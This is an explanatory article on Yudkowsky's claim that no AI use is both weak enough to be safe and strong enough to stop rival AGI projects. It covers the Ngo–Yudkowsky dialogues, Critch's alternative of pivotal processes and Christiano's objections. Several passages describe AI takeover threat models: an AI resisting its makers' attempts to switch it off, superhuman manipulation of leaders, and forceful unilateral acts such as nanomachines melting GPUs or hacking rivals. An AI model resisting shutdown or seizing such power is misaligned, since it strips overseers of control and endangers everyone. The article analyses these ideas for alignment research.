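# "No pivotal weak acts": Yudkowsky's claim that no AI use is both safe through weakness and decisive

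## What is a pivotal act, and what does Yudkowsky say does not exist?

In writing about AI risk, a pivotal act is one large action that someone takes with a very capable AI and that stops everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. In point 7, he claims that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that nothing people could do with an AI too weak to be dangerous would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

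If he is right, building only weak, harmless AI systems won't get the world safely past the arrival of dangerous ones. Somebody would have to make a dangerous system safe, or the world would have to stop building them.

Yudkowsky had presented much of the argument the year before, in a series of online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Soares moderated. Those conversations also spread the vocabulary. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked up the term "pivotal act" from context and never read the definition, which matters because the argument depends heavily on it.

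### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to learn and reason across most domains at least as well as people. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its makers intend, and unaligned if it pursues something else. Yudkowsky expects an unaligned AGI to be lethal for two reasons, set out in *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list on MIRI's website. The first is that intelligence can serve any goal, so an intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind ("orthogonality"). The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody in the way ("instrumental convergence"), so a machine with no ill will towards people may still have reason to get rid of them.

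Yudkowsky sets a low bar for alignment, so his claim that no weak system is enough does not depend on demanding perfect safety. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carries out some pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's page on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, originally used "pivotal" for any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, which included both an unaligned AI taking over the universe and somebody preventing it. This made it awkward to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since wrecking the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor changed the page with Yudkowsky's agreement, and Arbital's *Pivotal act* now limits the term to actions that make a large positive difference on that timescale.

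Yudkowsky calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that people will want to stretch but shouldn't. People can nearly always argue that their favourite project helps a little, for example because it advances mathematics and mathematics is useful for alignment. To rule out such arguments, he compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, because the game would go on as before. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, are not pivotal for the same reason. He considers a world government with a strong regime for monitoring dangerous technologies a borderline case.

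The Arbital definition is still somewhat wider than the one in point 6 of the 2022 list, which requires the act to prevent other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years of thinking per calendar day. This would not by itself stop anyone from building an unaligned AGI, and the researchers might fail. Arbital counts it as pivotal because a single team would no longer have to rush and would have almost unlimited time to check its work. Point 7 of the list uses the narrower definition.

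### Why anyone would need such an act

In point 4, Yudkowsky notes that GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He therefore expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers agreed to hold back, weaker ones would get there later. The agreement would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

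Yudkowsky's point 5 is that a cautious developer who builds only a weak system does nothing to stop the other five. His example is a sponge, which is very safe but does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for whichever laboratory comes next, from destroying the world six months later. (Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.) People often ask him why developers don't just use AI for some task that sounds safe. He says that almost always, either the task takes thinking too powerful to be harmless or, more often, it is harmless enough but leaves the next laboratory free to carry on.

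Yudkowsky therefore concludes in point 6 that somebody has to use an AGI to shut the danger down while only one or a few groups have one. People dispute whether this must be a single act by one actor or could be the joint work of many institutions.

Yudkowsky's figures for how long that somebody would have are guesses, and they vary. In a conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, he described a period of three months to two years in which very few actors have AGI. That was his best case, which assumed that many other social difficulties had already been resolved. In point 6 of the 2022 list, the next builder destroys the world "in six months or three years", and in point 7 it takes a year. He derives none of these numbers, but the argument doesn't need a precise one as long as the window is short compared with the time people would need to solve the problem some other way.

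### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". In the 2021 version, an AGI designs self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules, which spread through the open air and melt every GPU on Earth and nothing else.

He does not propose to do this, partly for a technical reason. The machines would have to find their targets in the messy real world without hurting anyone, and getting an AI to do that reliably would be needlessly difficult. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align. He also said that this act, like every other one he knows of, lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. The GPU example lets him discuss how much power is required and, if someone is outraged, truthfully answer that he isn't planning to do it.

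In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky calls burning all GPUs "a mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act would need. He also uses it to test other people's alignment proposals, by asking whether the method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail, he says, because the system couldn't do anything so large, or because a system that could would no longer be easy to align.

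The word "mild" is important here. If a much gentler act would be enough, the GPU example overstates the power needed by a lot, and a system that fails the GPU test might still be strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky does not name his preferred act in the conversation or the list, so readers cannot check how much less power it would require than the example.

Yudkowsky publicly advocates something different. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) calls for a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. States would enforce it, as a last resort, with a conventional airstrike on a rogue datacenter. He rejects unlawful violence, arguing that it would not work, whatever one thinks of its morality.

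### What point 7 says

Point 7 describes an act that meets three conditions. It uses an AGI that is passively safe, meaning too weak to do great damage even if it is unaligned. It does enough to keep anyone else's AGI from destroying the world the following year. And people cannot do it now but must wait for AI. Yudkowsky says the reason nobody in his community has managed to name such an act is "that nothing like that exists".

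Yudkowsky's example of a failed candidate is a plan to improve public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world. If it somehow did, he says, an open-source group would destroy the world a year later.

Yudkowsky makes the claim at two different strengths in the list. In point 11, he says that pivotal weak acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". In point 7, he makes the stronger claim that there are none to find, which a failed search alone doesn't establish. He argues that stopping every other builder takes abilities that people don't have and aren't close to having, and that a system with those abilities is dangerous.

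Yudkowsky makes his claim without symbols, but reconstructing it with three makes it easier to see what would count against it. Suppose that capability runs along a single scale.

- H is the most that people can do unaided.
- D is the least capability that is enough for a decisive act, one that really does stop the other builders.
- S is the most capability that a system can have while remaining passively safe.

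A pivotal weak act then requires

H < D ≤ S.

If D were no higher than H, people could act today and would not need an AI. If D is higher than S, any AI capable enough to do the job could also do terrible damage if it were unaligned. The claim is that no act has a D that is above H but no higher than S. Yudkowsky accepts that D is above H. He told Ngo that if the feat didn't take superintelligence "we could go do that thing right now", and that apparently no such human-doable act exists. For him, the claim therefore comes down to D being higher than S.

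H depends on a deadline. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives its author's view that people could build molecular machinery without AGI, and the guess that misaligned AGI will destroy us before we get there "the hard way". So H has to mean what people can do in time. H also depends on what they are willing to do. The treaty that Yudkowsky now wants would need no AI. If governments adopted it and it held, D would turn out to have been within human reach, and nobody would need to look for a pivotal weak act.

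The single scale is a simplification that matters to the argument. MIRI's own essay *The Problem* predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills in different domains. Such a system might have the one skill that a decisive act requires and lack all the skills that make an AI dangerous.

Arbital describes an extreme case of this, an AI in a sealed box that can output only proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so no human ever reads the AI's output. The operators learn only that the theorem is provable. The AI might be far better at mathematics than any person and still be about as safe as a clever AI can be. But it doesn't enable a pivotal act, since nobody has found an obvious way to save the world by learning that particular preselected theorems are provable. Yudkowsky grants that some reader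 may think of one tomorrow, and says that MIRI would then treat the AI as a high research priority.

If ability is measured on many scales instead of one, the claim is that no combination of skills is both sufficient for a decisive act and too limited to be dangerous. This rules out far more than the single-scale version, and failing to think of a counterexample is weaker evidence for it.

### What the claim leaves open

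In point 7, Yudkowsky denies that the AI used for a pivotal act could be a weak one. He thinks pivotal acts are possible, and has at least one in mind. He insists that nothing on his list is about impossibility in principle, and writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky doesn't think weak AI is useless. A cure for cancer would still be valuable, and, as he says in point 3, researchers can learn a good deal from weak systems before anyone runs a strong one. But these uses of weak AI wouldn't stop another laboratory from building a dangerous system.

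Yudkowsky's claim allows that a powerful AI could be safe, and overlooking this is the misreading that matters most for the rest of the debate. Passive safety is safety through weakness, but a system can also be safe by design. Point 9 compares such a system to a nuclear reactor, whose core is dangerous by nature and stays under control only as long as people maintain the design features that keep it from melting down. An AGI doing something pivotal would likewise be capable of killing everybody, but its builders would have succeeded in designing it not to.

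Yudkowsky believes that such a design is far beyond present methods. By 2024, according to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Soares held that humanity should not attempt it at its current level of cognitive ability, and should work on enhancing human cognition instead (Arbital lists a sufficiently large enhancement as a potential pivotal act). But his grounds for thinking the design is so far off are in points other than point 7, so someone could accept point 7 in full and still be quite hopeful about alignment.

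The edition on MIRI's website has "pivotal use" in point 6 and "pivotal weak use" in point 7, where the 2022 original has "act" in both. The opening of point 6, "We need to align the performance of some large task", now begins "Success in AI alignment means aligning", which sounds less like a call to action. Points 11 and 30 still have "pivotal weak act", so the change was either selective or unfinished. The footer dates the last update to 21 May 2025 and mentions "various other edits", but gives no reason for the change from "act" to "use". The conditions and the GPU example in point 7 are the same in both versions.

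## Why would an AI strong enough to be decisive be too strong to be passively safe?

Yudkowsky asks anyone who proposes a safe but decisive use of AI why people haven't already done the thing themselves. When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 8 September 2021, Ngo brought up an AI that outputs only a short, high-level description of a plan, which might leave it little room to manipulate the people carrying the plan out. Yudkowsky replied that he could write a very safe one immediately:

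`echo "Hey Richard, go save the world!"`

The command `echo` prints whatever text follows it. This program does output a high-level plan for saving the world, and nobody needs to fear it, but Richard still has to do all the work of figuring out how to save the world, which is the hard part.

If people could find and follow a proposed plan on their own, they could carry it out now without the AI. If the plan was too hard for people to find, the AI that found it had to understand many complicated things about the real world and work out which actions would lead to the intended result. Yudkowsky thinks that ability is dangerous in itself, because an AI that can steer events toward its makers' goals can also steer them elsewhere. A less ambitious plan could take less ability to find, but Yudkowsky expects that it wouldn't stop the other developers.

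Ngo suggested several ways to get useful plans from an AI without the danger. One was to have the AI write plans for people to read instead of acting on them. Yudkowsky answered that if a superintelligence is designing nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. Another was a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it, but said that somebody could always give it the real world as its next hypothetical. When Ngo asked about an AI that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating people, Yudkowsky said that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

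In notes he wrote a few days later, Soares argued that the danger lies in the plan itself, whoever or whatever wrote it. A plan that reliably brings about one particular outcome must include ways to recover when something goes wrong. An attempt by the AI's makers to switch it off is an obstacle to the plan, so a plan that is good at overcoming obstacles will tend to overcome that one too.

### The candidates

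The two men discussed several kinds of limited AI in 2021, and Yudkowsky was most interested in a theorem prover. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. In that case, he said, people could try to build a "shallow" mind, one that has memorised a vast number of patterns in proofs without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He wasn't sure it would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. If a pivotal act consisted entirely of proving a theorem, he would switch to working on that. But, as with Arbital's boxed prover, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would be a pivotal act.

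Pure pattern recognition fails for the same reason. Ngo argued that human goals come from emotions and reward signals that evolution built in, and that a mind without them would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky answered that if extremely good pattern recognition were enough for a pivotal act, it would immediately become the main direction of research.

Ngo then gave an example closer to science, an AI that studies a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than mathematics but less dangerous than ordinary science. Ordinary science includes designing experiments, which means planning how to make something informative happen. The AI wouldn't have to do that, because it would only read data from a collider it neither built nor ran. He agreed that this made the AI's work significantly less dangerous, but he couldn't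 see any pivotal act that used only the ability to study existing data.

Text prediction powerful enough to be decisive would not be safe. To get a decisive result, people would have to make the AI predict text that contains deep reasoning about how to achieve things. In Yudkowsky's view, they would then be trying to get the abilities of a full AGI through text prediction, and getting them that way would not make the AI any safer.

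Ngo's own two candidates were more political. The first was to monitor all potential AGI projects closely enough that the United States and China could cooperate without suspecting each other of secretly racing ahead. Yudkowsky replied that countries wouldn't accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI wasn't contributing much anyway. The second was to produce arguments or demonstrations that would frighten world leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky called that superhuman manipulation, and "just about the worst domain to try to align".

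His 2022 example of GPT-4 improving public debate on Twitter is too weak to be decisive. If GPT-4's arguments were so persuasive that governments reliably gave in to them, the example would become Ngo's second proposal and be too dangerous instead.

An AI that can design nanosystems and do nothing else is the hardest case for Yudkowsky's claim, because those nanosystems could be decisive. He asked whether such an AI could work the way a beaver builds dams, through specialised abilities and without a general ability to learn about the world. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default", and counted it among the more plausible miracles that might save everyone. He compared it with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and suggested that if designing nanomachines took the same kind of thinking as protein folding, people might be able to do it safely with AlphaFold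 3.

In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky listed what inventing nanotechnology would probably require, including throwing away generalisations that used to work, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. An AI would have to do this in fields where simulating a billion training examples is impractical. AlphaFold can't invent new concepts. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could do all that without also noticing that the world contains humans, and noticing itself.

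### Red cars, blue cars and safe training

In point 8 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky explains why he generally expects an AI that learns one ability to gain related ones. Nobody can build a system that is good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because what it learns from red cars also works for blue ones. Its makers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He likewise expects an AI that can solve very hard engineering problems to have most of what it needs to outwit people, even if nobody trained it to.

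His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint handaxes and scheming against each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants, which selection had never rewarded. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains, but GPT-3 turned out to be even more general than Yudkowsky had argued AI would be.

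The car example makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. Red and blue cars differ only in their paint, which doesn't affect driving, but the dispute is over whether designing molecules and manipulating people are nearly that similar. Yudkowsky was also more careful in 2021 than in point 8. He told Ngo that somebody could in principle build a red-car driver that can't drive blue cars at all, but that the first red-car driver produced by training would probably drive both.

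Point 11 is about training an AI in a safe setting, where it can fail millions of times at little cost, and then using it in the real world. If its abilities don't extend far beyond its training, it can't build nanotechnology, because nobody can afford a million failed attempts for it to learn from. If they do extend that far, it will be acting in conditions where nobody has tested it, and its alignment has to extend just as far. (Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagrees, for reasons that have to do with what many smaller uses of AI could achieve.)

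### Ngo's case for capable AI that does not seek power

Yudkowsky told Ngo that people who don't know what proving a theorem involves will imagine that mental abilities are more separate than they are. He later compared this to a watch whose minute and second hands might seem unconnected to someone who can't see that the same battery drives both. Ngo agreed, but said there was also an opposite bias. As long as people don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities, "we'll tend to lump them together as one thing". Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear. Neither had a way to measure which bias is larger, so our ignorance about intelligence doesn't favour either side.

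Ngo also argued that people want power for reasons that needn't apply to AI. Humans evolved in harsh environments and in societies that rewarded those who gained power, while evolution did very little to make them good at science. He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed "in a certain broad sense", but thought Ngo would overestimate how good an AI could get at science without also getting good at taking over the world. He also denied that the desire for power is only a leftover from evolution, arguing that sufficiently smart people can reason their way to it from their other goals.

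Ngo said that training an AI on science need not give it the other abilities it would need to take over. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might be excellent at interpreting the results, yet forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because long-term memory had never helped it during training. It might lack self-awareness for the same reason. Yudkowsky agreed that such limits were sensible precautions but doubted that they would hold. He cited the language model Transformer-XL, which by his account had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000.

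He also asked what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way. If a rock could save the world, he said, he could build Ngo "a very safe rock". Ngo proposed using the AI for alignment research, though he admitted that he hadn't been very specific.

Ngo also cited GPT-3 as evidence, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky attributed this to the enormous number of shallow patterns it had memorised, and didn't expect memorising more of them to produce an AGI. Ngo later found Yudkowsky's account of nanotechnology "fairly persuasive", but still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to get work out of narrow systems.

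Soares thought two disagreements remained. One was whether AI systems will acquire a deep, general ability that quickly makes them dangerous, and the other was how easily politics or harmless AI could end the danger. In the earlier notation, these are disagreements about S and D.

### How much the dilemma proves

The dilemma eliminates proposals one at a time, so it leaves open whether somebody will think of a better one. In 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his model of intelligence ruled out very little. When he asked himself whether he could explain how he knew that a safe designer of nanosystems was unlikely, he answered, "I'm really not sure I can."

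It is reasonable to require anyone relying on a pivotal act to save the world to name one, because nobody can carry out an act that nobody has thought of. But point 7 makes a stronger claim than this. Ngo remarked that talking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default".

An AI that can solve a problem too hard for people also isn't necessarily dangerous. People had worked on protein folding for decades, and AlphaFold 2 became very good at it with far less general intelligence than a person has. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he couldn't have predicted this. A problem can be hard for people because it takes more memory or speed than a brain has, and an AI that solves it needn't know anything about people. So whether an AI strong enough to be decisive would be too strong to be passively safe depends on why the plan is hard for people. Yudkowsky argues that it would be, mainly from his general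 view of how intelligence works.

The first half has a gap too. People might think of a plan but not have enough workers to carry it out. An AI could then be useful for the amount of work it does, without being any cleverer than the people who wrote the plan. The shortage of workers would also answer Yudkowsky's question about why nobody has done it already. The proposer would still have to show that a large amount of ordinary work could stop every other developer.

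### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is the best available test of how far an AI's abilities can go before it becomes dangerous, because Ngo and Yudkowsky both made predictions about it. Ngo predicted in 2021 that mathematics was like Go, so a shallow system could do it. Yudkowsky also felt that mathematics was shallower than science, but observed that "Go has fallen and Math has not".

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

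Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. According to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation. Computer scientists therefore don't expect anyone to find a fast way of doing better. Aaronson also wrote, the day after the release, that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

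Claude is a large language model that people use for all kinds of work, unlike the narrow theorem provers Yudkowsky had in mind. When Anthropic earlier asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a different result along the way, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

The evidence about OpenAI's model is less direct, because the company hasn't released it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls it an "internal frontier model", and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) says the company tries its models on open research problems while developing them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. All this suggests that it is a general model too.

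*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. So an expert's judgement may explain part of the success with the Riemann hypothesis, but it explains much less of OpenAI's success.

Ngo's prediction that AI could go far beyond people in mathematics before causing a catastrophe has come true. It is less clear whether he was right about the reason, because the systems might still be shallow or might have learned something deeper that also works elsewhere. They also don't test the red-car argument very well. Their makers trained them on much more than mathematics, so their other skills may not have come from learning to prove theorems.

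Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the Riemann proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's alarm is consistent with his 2021 view that a specialised prover might be fairly safe, because Claude isn't a specialised prover.

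Neither proof gives anyone a pivotal act. One is about how prime numbers are distributed and the other is about the limits of fast computation, and neither stops a rival laboratory from training its next model. Mathematics therefore largely fits Yudkowsky's dilemma, since even an extraordinary ability to prove theorems isn't decisive.

The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that the 2026 models are passively safe, since they might be behaving well because of their training rather than their weakness.

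## Must one actor do it in one act, or could many institutions do it together?

A decisive act needs much of its power to overcome resistance. In point 7 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky says people can't solve the problem now because other actors with about the same capabilities don't want it solved. If those actors agreed to cooperate, nobody would have to overpower them, and solving the problem might require only weak AI, or no AI at all. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued for something like this in two blog posts in 2022.

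### What the intention does

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His examples of force include hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending out tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running automated media campaigns to get them closed by legal means, and making threats. He objects mainly that such a plan does harm long before the institution has an AGI.

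Some of the harm occurs inside the institution, which has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to work with other organisations, and they will start to distrust each other as the team grows. If they get hold of a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. The rest of the harm comes from other labs finding out, for instance when staff change jobs. Those labs will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder and take more risks.

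Critch accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think it follows that the first lab to build a safe AGI must stop the rest. A lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation. He even wants humanity to have weapons that can destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse (EMP) devices, but he doesn't want AGI labs to plan them.

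All of this is prediction. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted a lab to shut down the others, but he said no successful lab held that view, so he could not cite an example of the damage.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would lead to regulation. Gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, has produced frightening results, and there are plenty of ideas for regulating it, yet the world hasn't banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be even harder to regulate, because everyone understands what a plague is and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research.

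Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act and ignoring the effects of intending it. Wentworth replied that listing problems with acting alone isn't enough, because what matters is which route is more likely to prevent extinction. He said Critch hadn't tried to show that getting all the major governments to act together would be as easy. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how everyone else would react. Critch's post does lack that comparison, but Wentworth gave no calculation to support his estimate either.

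Another commenter argued that after a team melted the GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and would probably have to govern the world afterwards. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the GPUs wouldn't be pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones. If so, destroying the existing GPUs once would take less power than a pivotal act needs, whereas Yudkowsky calls his example a mild overestimate of that power. The machines in his example replicate, so they might keep destroying new chips, but people would then look for a chip that the machines didn't recognise as a GPU.

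A third commenter suggested, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that happens to have an AI capable of one should use it. This would avoid Critch's hiring problem but do little about rivals' fear, since a rival that doesn't trust the team's judgement has no reason to feel safer because the team hadn't planned the act.

### Acts and processes

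Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, came out in June 2022, shortly after Yudkowsky's list. He quotes the core of point 7 and says he believes it is correct. Yudkowsky concludes from this point that somebody must learn to align an AI strong enough to be decisive, whereas Critch concludes that nobody should try to get the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system.

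Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies achieved the same outcome together, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory, that would be what he calls a pivotal process. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would be enough to make humanity safe, and admits that the idea needs a lot more work.

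Critch thinks a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is more practical, because nobody has to alarm the rest of the world or staff a lab with people willing to violate other people's boundaries. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who objected. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how scary such things are. A vague proposal sounds less scary, but nobody can tell whether it is until its author fills in the details.

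Other commenters tried to fill them in. One thought that a non-nuclear EMP would still need an explosive warhead, so a false alarm would mean launching a missile, perhaps from the United States into China or Russia. They also disagreed about whether a rogue AI could hack the system. A simple device with fixed code and few inputs can be extremely hard to hack, but a system that detects rogue AI is much more exposed because it has to process huge amounts of outside data and needs regular software updates.

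Yudkowsky's questions show that dividing the work among many institutions doesn't make the result any less forceful. Critch relies on consent, and had edited his first post to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". But a country that refuses hasn't consented, and somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Critch's argument about who should act still holds, because a lab that secretly plans to disable its rivals' hardware gives them a reason to race that an openly negotiated agreement between states doesn't.

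Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, objected to Critch's choice of alternatives. He agreed that people should look for something less destructive than melting GPUs, but thought they could find it among pivotal acts too. He suggested using AGI to build fast, accurate emulations of human brains and running thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who could keep track of AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any became dangerous. Unlike Arbital's fifty emulated researchers, who would only have had more time to think, these would also stop other people from building a lethal AI. This isn't a weak act, though, because, as commenters on Critch's first post pointed out, an AI good enough at neuroscience to make emulations possible would have to be fairly general.

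Bensinger also noted that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to let one happen. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. A slow process with many participants may be safer in the first sense and less safe in the second. Every added step is also another thing that can fail. He thought it unwise to make pivotal acts shameful to discuss if there were even a 10% chance that humanity would need one.

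One commenter answered that the definition of a pivotal act leaves out many small changes that might together be enough, such as a process that each year persuades another fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave roughly the same odds that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. Neither derived his figure. They disagreed mainly about whether AGI will arrive as a sudden invention, leaving no time for gradual change.

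### "We can't just go do that right now"

Point 7 assumes that people can't stop dangerous AI by ordinary political means. Paul Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky is too quick to dismiss politics.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, notes that many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its holder's will on the rest of the world. A lab would use this power for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see that as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a lab to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond.

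Christiano isn't especially optimistic about politics. He agrees with Yudkowsky that "don't build powerful AI" is a hard policy to achieve, because it needs international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had much less to gain by cheating. In 2019 he thought it about 50–50 whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. Still, he thinks political success is much more likely than human survival is by Yudkowsky's estimate. That estimate includes any chance that a lab saves the world with a pivotal act, so if Christiano is right, politics is also more likely to work than the lab. He says that preferring the lab requires extreme confidence about how governments work, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to know enough about government to justify it. But Christiano states most of his disagreements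 without arguing for them, and he gives no probability for political success.

Yudkowsky had already considered government control in 2021, when he and Ngo discussed whether the United States and China could keep other countries from taking the lead in AI. Ngo suggested that someone in the 1930s would have found the actual history of nuclear weapons "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well compared with earlier history. But he noted that uranium isn't available everywhere and that the centrifuges that enrich it were hard to build. He also expected AGI, unlike a bomb, to be like something that produces more gold as its owner turns up the power, until at some unknown point it sets the atmosphere on fire.

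Ngo then cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms over seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for seven years while software reduced its hardware requirements by that much, but he attached conditions. Governments would have to control all the chips used for training, with no more public GPU farms. The AGI would have to resemble a nuclear weapon, in that nobody would be tempted to make it more powerful and everybody would know exactly which settings would cause a catastrophe. He also worried that someone might discover a new approach to AI as important as deep learning, after which governments would have to control individual GPUs.

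Control gets harder as efficiency improves, even without a new approach. If a project needs 10,000 chips at the start and efficiency improves 44-fold every seven years, it needs about 230 chips after seven years and about five after fourteen. Governments that at first only had to find large datacenters would then have to find a few machines in a back room.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, described how an AI agreement might fail. He said the treaty against biological weapons didn't provide for verification because the powers that signed it didn't care much about those weapons. Nuclear and chemical treaties did, and he said the verification worked. In the equivalent failure for AI, countries would sign a pleasant statement of safety principles and then go on building AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

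### The turn to a treaty

In March 2023, Yudkowsky himself called for government control. In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved, which directly addresses the problem of the 44-fold gain. He would have liked to exempt AIs trained only on biology, without internet text or the ability to talk or plan, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

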